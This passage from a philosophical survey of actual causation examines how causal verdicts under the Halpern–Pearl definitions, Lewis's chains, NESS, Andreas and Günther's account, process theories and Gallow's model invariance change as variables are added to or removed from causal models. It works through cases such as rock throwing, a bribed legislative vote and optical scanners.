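Under the modified definition, A = 1 is never a cause by itself in M0, M1, M2 or any later model built this way, because we can hold the other variables only at their actual value of 1, and B then stays at 1 whatever value A takes.

But A = 1 can be part of a cause. In M1, A = 1 and X1 = 1 form a joint cause, because changing both to 0 makes B 0 and changing either alone doesn't. In M2, setting X1 to 0 while holding Y1 at 1 creates a mismatch and makes B 0. X1 = 1 is now a cause by itself, so the pair is no longer minimal. A = 1 can't belong to any other joint cause in M2 either, because any change that makes B 0 must alter X1 or Y1, and altering either one is enough. In M3, A = 1 is again part of a joint cause, this time with X2 = 1.

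| Model | Variable added | Is A = 1 a cause under the updated definition? | Is A = 1 part of a cause under the modified definition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M0 | None | No | No |
| M1 | X1 | Yes | Yes, with X1 = 1 |
| M2 | Y1 | No | No |
| M3 | X2 | Yes | Yes, with X2 = 1 |

Halpern proposed the modified definition partly because adding variables or normality to repair the updated one did not always seem satisfactory. The modified definition limits alternation but doesn't prevent it. A single event that is a cause under this definition remains one in every conservative extension, so the verdict on it can change only once, from no to yes. A joint cause loses its status only when some smaller part of it becomes a cause, and that part continues to satisfy AC2. The verdict on a fixed combination can therefore change at most twice, from no to yes and back to no. In the table, A = 1 keeps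 regaining its status as part of a cause only because each odd-numbered model adds a new event that forms a joint cause with it.

### Do the changes come from new paths?

Halpern and Hitchcock conjectured that new variables change verdicts only when they change the pattern of directed paths, the chains of arrows leading from one variable to another. These models fit the conjecture. M0 has no path from A to B, but adding X1 creates one, because B depends on A when X1 is 0. Adding Y1 gives X1 a second path to B, through Y1. The first change is surprising because it shows that a conservative extension can create a path between two old variables that no intervention on those variables would have revealed.

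The conjecture is less plausible if "pattern" means only the number of paths. In the fault tree for the fish lock, three paths lead to the lock staying shut, one each from the electricity, the public and the operator. Adding a variable for the alert system leaves three paths, but two of them now merge on the way. Under the original definition, this change stops the public's failure from counting as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock used the updated definition, under which the verdict doesn't change, so this isn't a counterexample to the conjecture as they meant it. But a theorem covering every version of the definition would have to take account of where paths meet as well as how many there are.

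New paths don't always matter, either, since no conservative extension can change the status of a but-for cause.

### Ruling out far-fetched witnesses

The witness in M1 sets X1 to 0, although in this context X1 would be 0 only if something interfered with it. Halpern responds to the alternation by excluding witnesses that are too abnormal.

A world is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables. A normality ordering compares worlds, and s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′. The relation is reflexive and transitive, but some pairs of worlds may not be comparable. The revised condition, AC2(a+), adds to AC2(a) the requirement that the witness world be at least as normal as the actual world. We can therefore suppose that something unusual didn't happen, but not that something stranger happened instead.

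In an earlier version, Halpern and Hitchcock gave each world a numerical rank, with higher numbers for less normal worlds. They applied it to a hospital with 100 doctors. Doctor 1 is responsible for Billy but forgets to give him his medicine, and Billy is still ill the next day. Any of the other 99 doctors could have treated him, so if normality is ignored, all 100 omissions are causes of his illness. The world in which Doctor 1 treats Billy has rank 1, the actual world has rank 2, and a world in which another doctor treats him has rank 3. Only Doctor 1's omission has a witness at least as normal as the actual world, so only that omission counts as a cause.

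Normality can also be used to grade causes instead of excluding them, by comparing their most normal witnesses. Halpern applies both methods to a voting example from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood. Jack and Jill live in an overwhelmingly Republican district, and neither votes. Jack, who usually votes Republican, saw no need to vote. Jill, who usually votes Democrat, was disgusted with the process. The plain definition makes both abstentions causes of the Republican victory, since either person could have tipped the result by voting Democrat if enough others had switched sides. A Democratic vote would be very abnormal for Jack but not for Jill. Halpern concludes that only Jill's abstention passes the strict test, and that grading makes hers the better cause. The strict verdict on Jill is doubtful, however, because her witness also needs many Republicans to vote Democrat, and it is hard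 to see why that would be as normal as what actually happened.

Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that this flexibility lets a modeller make any causal claim false by choosing an ordering that ranks the actual world above every possible witness. They think psychology and law place some limits on the choice. People's sense of what is normal depends on how often things happen, moral rules, institutional policies, and how things like hearts or spark plugs are supposed to work. In one experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a department's assistants were allowed to take pens but its professors were not, and participants were more inclined to name the professor's taking a pen as a cause than the assistant's. As with the choice of variables, Halpern and Hitchcock don't expect such considerations to single out one correct ordering.

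### When a non-cause has to stay a non-cause

Halpern's stability theorem needs a condition on the new variables. A world s violates the equation for a variable V if V's value in s differs from the value the equation gives in the actual context when every other endogenous variable has its value in s. A model and context *respect the equations* for V if no world that violates V's equation is at least as normal as the actual world.

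The larger model must also be a conservative extension in a slightly stronger sense than before. For any setting of the old variables, the two models' normality orderings must agree on whether the resulting world is at least as normal as the actual one.

Suppose that X = x is not a cause of φ in the smaller model, and that the larger model respects the equations for all the new variables. Then, by Halpern's Theorem 6.3, either X = x is still not a cause in the larger model, or some strictly smaller part of X = x is a cause in the smaller model.

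To see why, suppose that X = x is a cause of φ in the larger model. Its witness world must be at least as normal as the actual one, so it can't violate the equation for any new variable. Each new variable in W must therefore already have the value its equation would give it, and we can remove the new variables from W without changing the world. The remaining witness contains only old variables, so it also makes φ false in the smaller model. AC2(b) requires nothing there that it didn't already require in the larger model, and the orderings agree about the world's normality. X = x therefore satisfies AC1 and AC2 in the smaller model. If it still isn't a cause there, it must fail minimality, which means that part of it is already a cause.

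Because a single event has no smaller part, a single event that is not a cause never becomes one under these assumptions (Corollary 6.4). In M1, the assumption makes X1 = 0 abnormal when U is 1. This rules out the witness that made A = 1 a cause, so the alternation never begins.

Corollary 6.5 covers joint causes too. Under the same assumptions, nothing can go from cause to non-cause and back to cause. Let M1, M2 and M3 now be any three models in a row, and suppose that X = x is a cause in M1 and M3 but not in M2. By the theorem, some smaller part of it, X′, must be a cause in M2. X′ can't be a cause in M1, because X = x is a minimal cause there. By the theorem again, some still smaller part must then be a cause in M1, which contradicts the minimality of X = x.

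These results protect only negative verdicts. A cause can still become a non-cause when someone adds the right variable, as Billy's throw did.

### A joint cause that appears and disappears

A combination of events can still go from non-cause to cause to non-cause, even when every model respects the equations. Halpern's example is a voter, A, whose vote is read by two optical scanners. The candidate wins if A votes for the candidate, if the first scanner registers the vote, or if both scanners do:

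Scan1 = A, Scan2 = A, Both = Scan1 ∧ Scan2
Win = A ∨ Scan1 ∨ Both

All the variables are 1, and all the worlds in this first model are equally normal. If we set A to 0 and let Scan2 follow it, the win depends on Scan1. So Scan1 = 1 is a cause by itself, and by minimality the two scans together are not a cause.

The second model adds First = Scan1 ∧ ¬A, which represents the first scanner registering a vote that A didn't cast, and changes the last equation to Win = A ∨ First ∨ Both. First has the same role here that BH had for Billy. Its actual value is 0, and if we return it to 0 while A is 0, Scan1 = 1 can't produce the win without the second scanner. Neither scan is a cause by itself any more. But with A at 0, the two scans together still make Both equal to 1, and the candidate wins even if First is 0. The two scans are now a joint cause, without any violation of the equation for First.

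The third model adds a similar variable for the combined reading, Second = Both ∧ ¬A, with Win = A ∨ First ∨ Second. The actual value of Second is also 0. When A is set to 0 and First and Second are held at their actual values, the candidate loses whatever the scanners read, so the joint cause disappears.

The only reason the pair was not a cause in the first model is that one of its members was a cause by itself. The pair temporarily became a cause when that member stopped being one. If the question were only whether the scanners had anything to do with the win, the answer would be yes in the first two models and no in the third.

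### How much the normality assumption asks for

Halpern calls the assumption "clearly quite a strong one". A normality ordering compares worlds by the values of their endogenous variables and generally does not depend on the context, so it can rank a world where neither Suzy nor Billy throws as perfectly normal even though both throw in the actual context. Requiring the ordering to respect the equation for a new variable amounts to saying that it is normal for that variable to do whatever the actual context makes it do.

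Halpern thinks this is often reasonable for variables that a modeller left out. People tend not to mention things that take their expected values, and if a feature made a difference in ordinary circumstances, someone would probably have noticed it sooner. A child may first learn that throwing a rock breaks a bottle, and later that the rock has to hit it. That should change the child's causal judgements, but few further discoveries will matter. For the assassins, he suggests a variable with three values: present and using poison, present and not using it, and absent. Absence is the normal value. If an assassin is in fact absent, treating the other two values as abnormal seems fair.

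The argument is weaker when the new variable has an unusual value. Suppose a hospital's backup generator (A) is running, its lights (B) are on, and its mains supply (X1) is working. Where power cuts are rare, a world with no mains supply is less normal than the actual one, so the running generator doesn't cause the lights to be on. In a city with blackouts most evenings, the working mains supply is unusual. A world with no power from either source may then be at least as normal as the actual one, and adding X1 makes the generator a cause. Investigators often look for such unusual facts, so the assumption is least safe when someone has a reason to add a variable.

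The assumption also causes a problem for the modified definition. Halpern's proof works for that definition too, since it only removes new variables from W. A single event that is a cause under the modified definition also keeps its witness, and the agreement between the orderings keeps that witness normal enough. So with normality and respect for the equations, whether a single event counts as a cause under the modified definition never changes in a conservative extension. But Suzy's throw is not a cause by itself under this definition in the coarse model of the rocks, so adding SH and BH couldn't make it one. The witness that usually makes it a cause holds BH at 0 when only Billy throws, which violates the equation for BH. To keep the standard verdict on Suzy, a defender of the modified definition has to say that this world is normal enough, and so give up the assumption that guarantees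 stability.

### Equivalence beyond conservative extension

Another response is to deny that M0 and M1 describe the same causal facts in different detail. Beckers (2021) argues in *Equivalent Causal Models* that conservative extension is too weak a test of whether two models do this. Beckers wants a relation strong enough that a modeller can use either of two models that are equivalent with respect to their shared variables. Two models with exactly the same variables should be equivalent only if they are identical. The number of arrows or paths between two variables should not matter, though, because a modeller can always insert another variable along an arrow.

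Beckers's definition has two parts, one for how values determine other values and one for the causal graph.

The first part, functional equivalence, is defined in terms of direct sufficiency. A set of values x is directly sufficient for y if setting the variables to x guarantees y in every context and for every setting of the other endogenous variables. It is sufficient for y if a chain of directly sufficient steps leads from x to y. Two models are functionally equivalent if the same sufficiency relations hold in both among the values of their shared variables, including the exogenous ones. Conservative extension requires only that the same relations of weak sufficiency hold, where x is weakly sufficient for y in a given context if setting the variables to x results in y when the remaining variables follow their equations. Beckers proves that functional equivalence implies sameness of weak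 sufficiency and that the converse is false.

The two rock-throwing models are not functionally equivalent, even though one is a conservative extension of the other. In the coarse model, Billy's throw (BT = 1) is sufficient for the bottle to break (BS = 1). It isn't sufficient in the detailed model, because Billy's throw guarantees a hit only if Suzy's rock doesn't hit first, and someone could intervene to keep the bottle intact by setting both SH and BH to 0. Beckers uses an example with a similar structure to argue that a conservative extension can change the role of an old variable.

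Causal equivalence also requires a second part, structural equivalence, which concerns ancestors. Having x rather than x′ is a potential parent of having y rather than y′ if, in some context and with some setting of the other variables, changing X from x to x′ changes Y from y to y′. It is an actual parent if this happens with the other variables at their actual values. An ancestor is connected to its descendant by a chain of parents, and Beckers lets several variables act together at each step. Suppose one model has E = 2C and another has A = C, B = C and E = A + B. Changing C from 0 to 1 changes E from 0 to 2 in both, and it shouldn't matter that the second model has two paths from C to E. Two models are structurally equivalent if they agree about all potential and actual ancestors of this joint kind among their shared variables.

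M0 and M1 share the variables U, A and B, and are functionally equivalent. In both, U = 1 is sufficient for B = 1 and U = 0 is sufficient for B = 0, whether or not A is set. No value of A is sufficient for either value of B. In M1 the chain from U = 1 to B = 1 may run through X1, but chains of any length count.

M0 and M1 fail the structural test, so they are not causally equivalent. In M1, with U at 1 and X1 at 0, changing A from 1 to 0 changes B from 1 to 0, so A is a potential ancestor of B, which it isn't in M0. One of Beckers's examples has almost the same form. It compares a model with Y = D and X = D to a larger one in which V = D and Y = (V ∧ X) ∨ D. The same sufficiency relations hold among the shared variables in both models, but X is an ancestor of Y only in the larger one.

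M1 and M2 aren't equivalent either. In M2, with A and Y1 at their actual value of 1, changing X1 to 0 changes B, so X1 is an actual ancestor of B. In M1, with A at 1, changing X1 has no effect. So the first two reversals come from moves between models that Beckers would count as causally different.

Beckers proposes that a good definition of actual causation should give the same verdict in any two equivalent models. A definition whose verdict alternates along this sequence hasn't yet broken that rule. The rule still constrains definitions, because simple refinements, such as putting one variable in the middle of a single arrow, produce equivalent models. It is also more plausible than requiring stability under every conservative extension, since then looking more closely at the rocks could never change our verdict about Billy's throw.

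However, the test needs both models. Beckers proves that if X is an ancestor of Y in a model, it remains one in any conservative extension of that model. But a conservative extension can also add an ancestor, as M1 does. Someone who has only M0 could carry out every possible intervention on A and B, find that M0 predicts all the results correctly, and still be unable to tell that A would matter if X1 were 0.

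## How do the main accounts of actual causation compare under the same refinements?

Every reversal so far has come from some version of the HP definition. Other accounts of causation look for a chain of dependence, for conditions that were enough for the effect, or for a physical process, and one of them might give steadier verdicts. We can check by describing one story in more and less detail and applying each account to every description. (Accounts on which a cause makes its effect more probable also depend on a choice of population, so they need a test of their own.)

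### One vote, five models

The story comes from Gallow. A bill to cut corporate taxes needs one more vote, and donors have paid two legislators, Sammy and Tammy. Tammy's constituents dislike the bill, so she will vote for it only if the donors haven't already paid Sammy. Sammy votes yes, Tammy votes no, and the bill passes by a single vote. Let C be 1 if the donors pay Sammy, D be 1 if Sammy votes yes, A be 1 if the donors pay Tammy, B be 1 if Tammy votes yes, and E be 1 if the bill passes:

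D = C
B = A ∧ ¬C
E = B ∨ D

The donors pay both, so A, C, D and E are 1 and B is 0. This is early preemption, because the payment to Sammy stops Tammy's vote well before the bill passes. In late preemption, such as the rock-throwing story, the backup is still on its way until the effect happens. It seems clear that the money paid to Sammy caused the bill to pass and that the money paid to Tammy didn't. The test is whether C = 1 is a cause of E = 1 under a given account.

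Gallow's rules for removing variables give three coarser models:

- Without D: B = A ∧ ¬C, E = B ∨ C
- Without A: D = C, B = ¬C, E = B ∨ D
- Without A and B: D = C, E = ¬C ∨ D

A has to be removed before B, because Gallow's rules don't allow removing a variable with two parents, such as Lights in the thunderstorm example.

We can also add Sammy's health to the model. He can't vote if he is too ill to attend, so let H be 1 if he is well, and let D = C ∧ H. Sammy was well, and replacing H with 1 gives back the full model. We now have five models of the same vote. By Gallow's standards, if the most detailed model is correct, so are the other four.

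### Chains of dependence

If the donors had not paid Sammy, Tammy would have voted yes and the bill would have passed anyway. This is true in all five models, so the simple but-for test gives the same wrong verdict in each, that the payment was not a cause.

David Lewis's remedy, in *Causation* (1973), was to look for intermediate steps. As Baltimore (2011) summarises the theory, one event causally depends on another, distinct event if both happened and the first would not have happened without the second. One event causes another if a chain of such dependences connects them. Sammy's yes vote depends on the payment. The bill's passing depends on his vote, because if he had taken the money and then voted no, Tammy would still have voted no. The payment is therefore a cause of the bill's passing.

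The second step relies on Lewis's rule against backtracking, which means reasoning from a supposed change to what would have had to be different earlier. The rule excludes the objection that if Sammy had voted no, it would have been because nobody had paid him, and then Tammy would have voted yes. Lewis explains, in a passage reprinted with his *Postscripts to "Causation"*, that without the intermediate event, the cause would still have been there to interfere with the backup but would somehow have failed to produce that event.

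If we remove D, there is no chain. The bill's passing doesn't depend directly on the payment to Sammy. Tammy's no vote does depend on that payment, but the bill's passing doesn't depend on her voting no, since a yes would only have added a vote. Removing A, or both A and B, leaves the chain through D intact.

Lewis has a good reply to Gallow's charge of instability, which applies only to a version of Lewis's theory confined to a model's variables. Lewis's own theory requires a chain of events in the world, whether or not a modeller has listed them, and Sammy still voted even if a model leaves out D. On this view, a chain found in a correct model establishes causation, but the lack of one may just mean that the model is too coarse.

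Even under the confined version, the verdict can change at most once as conservative extensions add variables. Each extension preserves every dependence between the old variables, and therefore every old chain, so it can turn a non-cause into a cause but never the reverse. Under the updated HP definition, by contrast, the verdict can alternate.

This also means that once a refinement produces a mistaken verdict, further refinement cannot correct it. Gallow describes Chris, who smokes, gets cancer, has chemotherapy and survives. In a model with only the smoking and the survival, the survival does not depend on the smoking. If we add the cancer and the chemotherapy, each event depends on the one before, so the smoking counts as a cause of Chris's survival, and adding more medical detail cannot change that.

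The reply doesn't help with the rocks either. Until Suzy's rock lands, Billy's is on its way to an intact bottle, so the shattering doesn't depend on any stage of her rock's flight. Listing more events along its path therefore doesn't produce a chain of dependence. Lewis later considered a different kind of refinement, "piecemeal causation", in which two long processes aren't connected by a chain as wholes, but can be divided into parts that are.

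### Holding the backup fixed

Most authors who use causal models handle the vote example by holding B fixed. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock 2001) does this with active routes. A route is a sequence of variables in which each appears in the equation for the next. To test a route from C to E, we keep the actual value of every variable that is on another route from C to E but not on this one. The route is active if E then depends on C, and C is a cause of E if at least one route between them is active.

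To test the route from C through D to E, we hold B at 0. If the donors don't pay Sammy, he votes no, Tammy still votes no, and the bill fails. The route is active, so the payment is a cause. Removing D leaves a direct route from C to E, which is active for the same reason.

Removing A and B changes the verdict. In E = ¬C ∨ D, setting C to 0 makes E 1 whatever value D has. The equation now includes Tammy's response to the missing payment, so there is no separate variable for that response to hold fixed. Hitchcock also defines a weaker kind of active route, which allows some changes to variables off the route and so handles cases such as two rocks that land together. It doesn't help here, because no change to D stops E from being 1 when C is 0.

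The three HP definitions give the same results. In the first four models, C = 1 is a cause, with B = 0 as the witness. In the model without A and B, no witness exists, and the payment isn't part of a joint cause either, because D = 1 is a cause by itself.

Defenders of these accounts might be able to borrow Lewis's reply and hold fixed any fact about the world, whether or not the model has a variable for it. Stephen Yablo's account comes close to this. On his view, an effect *de facto* depends on a cause if, with certain actual facts held fixed, the effect would not have happened without the cause. Tammy's no vote is a fact even if no model has a variable for it, so it could be among those held fixed.

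If we could hold any fact fixed, any event would be a cause of any other. Andreas and Günther point out in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* that "either C happened or E didn't" is true whenever C and E both happened. If we hold this fact fixed and suppose that C didn't happen, it follows that E didn't happen.

Yablo therefore restricts which facts we may hold fixed according to what the effect needs. Without the payment to Sammy, the bill would have needed the payment to Tammy. If we hold fixed that Tammy votes no, the bill no longer needs her payment, because she would vote no even if paid. This is the right kind of fact to hold fixed because doing so removes a need. The fact must also be more natural than any wrong alternative, and Yablo leaves "natural" largely unexplained.

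Andreas and Günther use the rock-throwing example to show how much Yablo's account depends on which facts count as natural. In fact, Suzy's rock is never far ahead of Billy's. If we hold this fixed and imagine that Billy doesn't throw, his rock stays in his hand, so hers can't get far from it and the bottle survives. The fact passes the test of needs and doesn't seem especially unnatural, so Billy's throw may count as a cause. Yablo's account avoids the modeller's choice of variables, but it needs a ranking of facts by naturalness, which plays much the same role.

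### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a condition is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS). This means that it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the effect and would not have been enough without it. Applying the test doesn't require working out what would have happened without the cause.

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, states the NESS test in terms of structural equations. C = c directly NESS-causes E = e if there are other variables W with actual values w such that C = c and W = w together guarantee E = e by E's own equation, whatever values the remaining variables take, while W = w alone doesn't. C = c NESS-causes E = e if a chain of direct NESS-causes connects them.

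Under NESS, the payment is a cause in all five models. In the full model, C = 1 guarantees D = 1, and D = 1 guarantees E = 1. When H is included, C = 1 and H = 1 together guarantee D = 1, but H = 1 alone doesn't. Without D, C = 1 guarantees E = 1 directly. In the model without A and B, where holding the backup fixed failed, the payment is still a cause because D = 1 still guarantees E = 1.

Despite this result, NESS isn't stable in general. In another of Gallow's cases, a dog bites Michael's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left, and the taxi stops. Suppose the coarse model has variables for whether the dog bites him, whether he wants a taxi and whether one stops. The taxi stops exactly when he wants one, so the bite isn't a cause. Now add a variable for which hand he raises: left, right or neither. The bite and his wanting a taxi together guarantee "left", though wanting a taxi alone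 doesn't, and "left" guarantees that the taxi stops. The bite is now a NESS-cause of the taxi's stopping. In the rock-throwing case, Billy's throw is a NESS-cause in the coarse model but not once SH and BH are added.

Lewis objected in 1973 that accounts based on sufficiency tend to confuse causation with other causal relations. Wright later answered part of this objection by requiring *causal* sufficiency, based on laws that run from causes to effects, and Beckers treats structural equations as laws of this kind. The equations give the direction of causation, but they can't determine whether a chain such as the dog bite should count as causation.

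Beckers objects that NESS ignores whether the cause made a difference. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, her not throwing is a NESS-cause of the shattering. Beckers's *counterfactual NESS* definition (CNESS) therefore adds a condition. C = c must NESS-cause E = e along some path, and there must be an alternative value c′ such that C = c′ would not NESS-cause E = e along that path or any of its subpaths. A path here lists only the variables between C and E, so a direct link is an empty path, and the empty path is a subpath of every path.

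In the full model, paying Sammy brings about E = 1 through D, whereas not paying him would have done so through B, so the payment is a CNESS-cause. When A and B are removed, paying him still brings about E = 1 through D, but not paying him would guarantee E = 1 directly, because E = ¬C ∨ D. This direct route is the empty path, so the condition fails and the payment is not a CNESS-cause. Beckers uses the same two equations, E = D ∨ ¬C and D = C, to prove that NESS can count something as a cause even when its absence would also have been enough for the effect.

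CNESS can also change its verdict when D alone is removed, although this doesn't happen in the actual story. Suppose the donors pay only Tammy, who votes yes. Without D in the model, their not paying Sammy isn't a cause of the bill's passing, because paying him would have guaranteed the result directly, along the empty path. With D in the model, it is a cause, because paying him would have worked through D, which is not on the path through B. According to Beckers's later work on equivalent models, this sort of refinement, which puts Sammy's vote in the middle of a single arrow, should not change a good definition's verdicts.

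### Removing information instead of causes

Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, also begin with sufficiency. They delete information about what happened until the model no longer settles whether the effect occurred, and then check whether adding the cause brings the effect back. Their definition for single events has three conditions:

- C and E both happened.
- For some part of the actual facts, the equations and those facts leave E open, but setting C to its actual value guarantees E. This must remain true when we also set any other variables to their actual values.
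- There is no part of the actual facts, leaving out C, that leaves E open and from which the *absence* of C would guarantee E.

In the full model, suppose we know only that Tammy votes no. The bill might pass or fail. If we add that the donors pay Sammy, it passes, whichever other actual facts we impose. The payment to Tammy fails this test because it could make the bill pass only through her voting yes, which she didn't do. The third condition doesn't rule out the payment to Sammy. If we know that the donors paid Tammy, we know that the bill passes, so E isn't open. If we don't know that, not paying Sammy doesn't guarantee either outcome.

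Removing D makes no difference, but removing A does. Without A, the equations are D = C, B = ¬C and E = B ∨ D, so the bill passes whatever the donors do about Sammy. Deleting facts can never leave E open, so nothing counts as a cause of the bill's passing. Likewise, if we take Billy's throw for granted and remove it from the model, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause of the shattering.

Adding H also changes the verdict. Suppose we know only that the donors paid Tammy. E is now open, because they might have paid Sammy when he was too ill to vote. If we then add that they didn't pay Sammy, Tammy votes yes and the bill passes. This violates the third condition, so the payment to Sammy is not a cause. The rock-throwing example avoids this problem because Suzy's hit, rather than her throw, stops Billy's rock. Her throw is still a cause after we add a background condition for her rock to reach the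 bottle.

| Account | H added | Full model | D removed | A removed | A and B removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| But-for dependence | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lewis's chains, within the model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hitchcock's active routes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| De facto dependence, within the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| HP, all three versions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
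| NESS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CNESS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Andreas and Günther (2022) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Andreas and Günther would not accept that "yes" is always the right answer. With A removed, the equations also describe a railway switch. Flipper flips the switch and the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Most people deny that the flip caused the arrival, but Hitchcock's account and the HP definitions count it as a cause, because the arrival depends on the flip if we hold fixed that the train isn't on the left-hand track. Andreas and Günther see this as a problem of principle, since the method that deals with preemption gives the wrong answer for switches.

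This is a fair criticism, but their definition has the opposite problem. The answer should be "no" for the train and "yes" for the bill, and no definition that uses only the equations and actual values can give both. Andreas and Günther reply that a realistic switch differs from preemption because each track has its own background conditions, such as being clear. But the model of the realistic switch has exactly the same equations as the model of the vote with H added. Sammy's vote also had background conditions, so on this account, whether the story counts as preemption or as a switch depends on which of those conditions the modeller includes.

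The full model also fits a second story. A boulder falls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and is unhurt. Let C stand for the boulder falling, D for the hiker ducking, A for there being no second boulder, B for there being no boulder on its way to the hiker, and E for the hiker being unhurt. The equations and values are the same as in the vote, yet the boulder's fall didn't cause the hiker to be unhurt. The 2022 paper concedes that its definition can't distinguish stories with the same equations and values.

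In their later paper, Andreas and Günther use the second boulder to object to the HP definitions with normality added. Without A in the model, normality can exclude the witness, in which a boulder that never fell is still on its way. Adding A allows an unremarkable witness in which the second boulder falls instead, so the first boulder's fall becomes a cause or part of one. The objection assumes that the hiker wouldn't notice the second boulder. If the hiker would duck for either boulder, this witness disappears.

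Andreas and Günther's later account is called "epochetic" because it relies on suspending judgement about the effect. Its verdicts also depend on how an equation is written. For the soldiers who receive the same order from a sergeant and a major, they write E = C ∨ (A ∧ ¬C), where C is the major's order and A the sergeant's. They count only the major's order, which takes priority, as a cause. This equation is logically equivalent to E = C ∨ A, which treats the two orders alike. They get the intuitive answer without adding a variable, but rewriting an equation in an equivalent form can change what caused what. In their separate *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, they aim to explain causation reductively, without taking causal relations as given.

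### Following the physical process

Process theories seem to avoid choosing variables. Wesley Salmon proposed that causal processes are those that can carry a mark. For example, a beam of light stays red after passing through a red filter, while a moving shadow does not keep such a change. Phil Dowe replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as energy and momentum. On his view, a causal process is the history of an object that has a conserved quantity, and a causal interaction is an exchange of such a quantity between processes.

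Suzy's rock carried momentum to the bottle and Billy's didn't, whether or not the model includes a variable for Billy's rock hitting the bottle. A process theory can therefore identify Suzy's throw as the cause without using a witness or a hypothetical miss.

This view has trouble with causation by absence. The doctor who forgot Billy's medicine sent nothing to Billy, so the omission didn't cause his continuing illness. Prevention raises the same problem, since someone who catches a ball before it reaches a window exchanges momentum with the ball but not with the window. Counterfactual accounts have the reverse problem with omissions. Unless they take normality into account, they count all 100 doctors' omissions as causes of Billy's continuing illness.

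Dowe accepts this consequence. As Andreas and Günther report, he holds that omissions and preventions aren't genuine causes but can still figure in true counterfactual claims about genuine causation. They object that preventing an event seems to be just causing it not to happen. Jonathan Schaffer argues that absences also occur inside ordinary causal chains. In many guns, pulling the trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring. The spring then moves because the catch no longer restrains it, not because the trigger pushes it. If links like this aren't causal, pulling the trigger doesn't cause the gun to fire.

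In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis objects more broadly to theories that identify causation with one mechanism. The world may contain many different causal mechanisms, yet we ordinarily think of causation as one thing that they have in common. Such a theory has to explain what unites all the cases, and Lewis thinks this is hardest when absences are causes, effects or intermediate steps.

Process theories also still depend partly on how events are described. Tammy's no vote sent a signal to whoever counted the votes, so a physical process runs from her donors' money to the final count, just as one runs from the money Sammy's donors gave. To say that only the money from Sammy's donors contributed to the bill's *passing*, we have to specify which features of the count matter, and exchanges of energy don't determine that.

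### Causality without causal models

A more recent proposal keeps counterfactuals but drops the requirement of a causal model. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Rafael Pass generalise the modified HP definition to any framework that says which counterfactuals are true. One such framework is Lewis's, which uses possible worlds ordered by how close they are to the actual one. They call A a cause of B relative to a chosen set of sentences if:

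- A and B are both true;
- some true sentence τ in the set is such that, if A had been false and τ true, B would have been false;
- no weaker sentence in the set could replace A in the second condition.

The sentence τ replaces the variables held at their actual values. If the set contains only statements such as "BH = 0" and conjunctions of them, Halpern and Pass prove that the new definition agrees with the modified HP definition in every causal model. The new definition can also handle causes and effects that HP can't, including disjunctions, beliefs and counterfactuals inside other counterfactuals.

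It doesn't remove the dependence on description, because leaving a sentence out of the set has the same effect as leaving its variable out of the model. Suppose the world contains everything in the full model of the vote, but the chosen sentences mention only A, C, D and E. Then no available τ specifies that Tammy votes no. If the donors hadn't paid Sammy, Tammy would have voted yes, so the payment isn't a cause. The payment becomes a cause if the sentence "B = 0" is added to the set.

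Adding sentences to the set can also produce bad verdicts. Halpern and Pass consider the sentence "Suzy's rock doesn't hit or Billy's rock doesn't hit", which is true because Billy's rock didn't hit. If Billy doesn't throw and this sentence is kept true, their rule for counterfactuals in causal models allows a case in which neither rock hits. The bottle survives in that case, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of the shattering. If the set allows every disjunction, it includes "A or not B", and every truth becomes a cause of every other truth, as would happen on Yablo's account without its restrictions.

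Lewis can let his chains run over all events, but Halpern and Pass can't make a similar reply, because their definition becomes trivial if τ can be any true sentence. They have to limit the set of sentences from which τ is chosen, and limiting it to simple statements and their conjunctions requires first deciding which statements are simple.

The ordering of worlds is also a choice. If the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw is one where neither child does, his throw is a but-for cause of the shattering. This is backtracking, which causal models forbid but some psychologists and philosophers want to allow. Halpern and Pass can rule it out by requiring τ to hold the background conditions fixed, so whether backtracking is allowed also depends on the choice of sentences.

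In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, the possible-worlds version arguably does better than the HP definition. Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a secret 100-digit code, and it explodes. Under the HP definition, his running away is a cause because he could have entered the right code instead. Under the possible-worlds version, with only simple statements and their conjunctions available, the answer depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed. If he didn't know the code, running away wasn't a cause. Halpern and Pass add that for a one-digit code the HP verdict is arguably better.

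## Can a theory give the same verdict in every correct model?

Most accounts did not give the same verdict on the payment to Sammy in all five models of the vote. Gallow regards this as a defect in the accounts. He thinks a theory should give the same causal verdicts in every correct model of a situation. In 2018 he drafted a theory to meet this demand, and he published a revised version as *A model-invariant theory of causation* (Gallow 2021).

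### One model or all of them

Gallow calls his demand Model Invariance. Suppose M and M† are correct models that both contain the variables C and E. Then C = c caused E = e in M if and only if C = c caused E = e in M†.

A definition of causation gives a verdict relative to one model, and any cause and its effect appear together in a great many correct models. If Model Invariance holds, we only have to check one of them. If it fails, we need a way to combine the verdicts, and Gallow mentions two. We could say that C = c caused E = e if it does so in *some* correct model. One such model would then establish causation, but we would have to check every correct model to rule it out. Or we could require C = c to be a cause in *every* correct model, in which case we would have to check them all to establish causation but could rule it out with one.

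Both rules also give bad verdicts when we combine them with the accounts already described. With the HP definition, the "every" rule implies that the payment to Sammy didn't cause the bill to pass, because it isn't a cause in the model without A and B. With Lewis's chains, the "some" rule makes Chris's smoking a cause of his survival. And if all the models in Halpern's alternating sequence are correct, A = 1 is a cause under the "some" rule but not under the "every" rule.

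### Which variables can go

How much Model Invariance demands depends on which models are correct, so Gallow adds two principles about correctness:

- **Exogenous Reduction:** removing an inessential exogenous variable from a correct model leaves a correct model.
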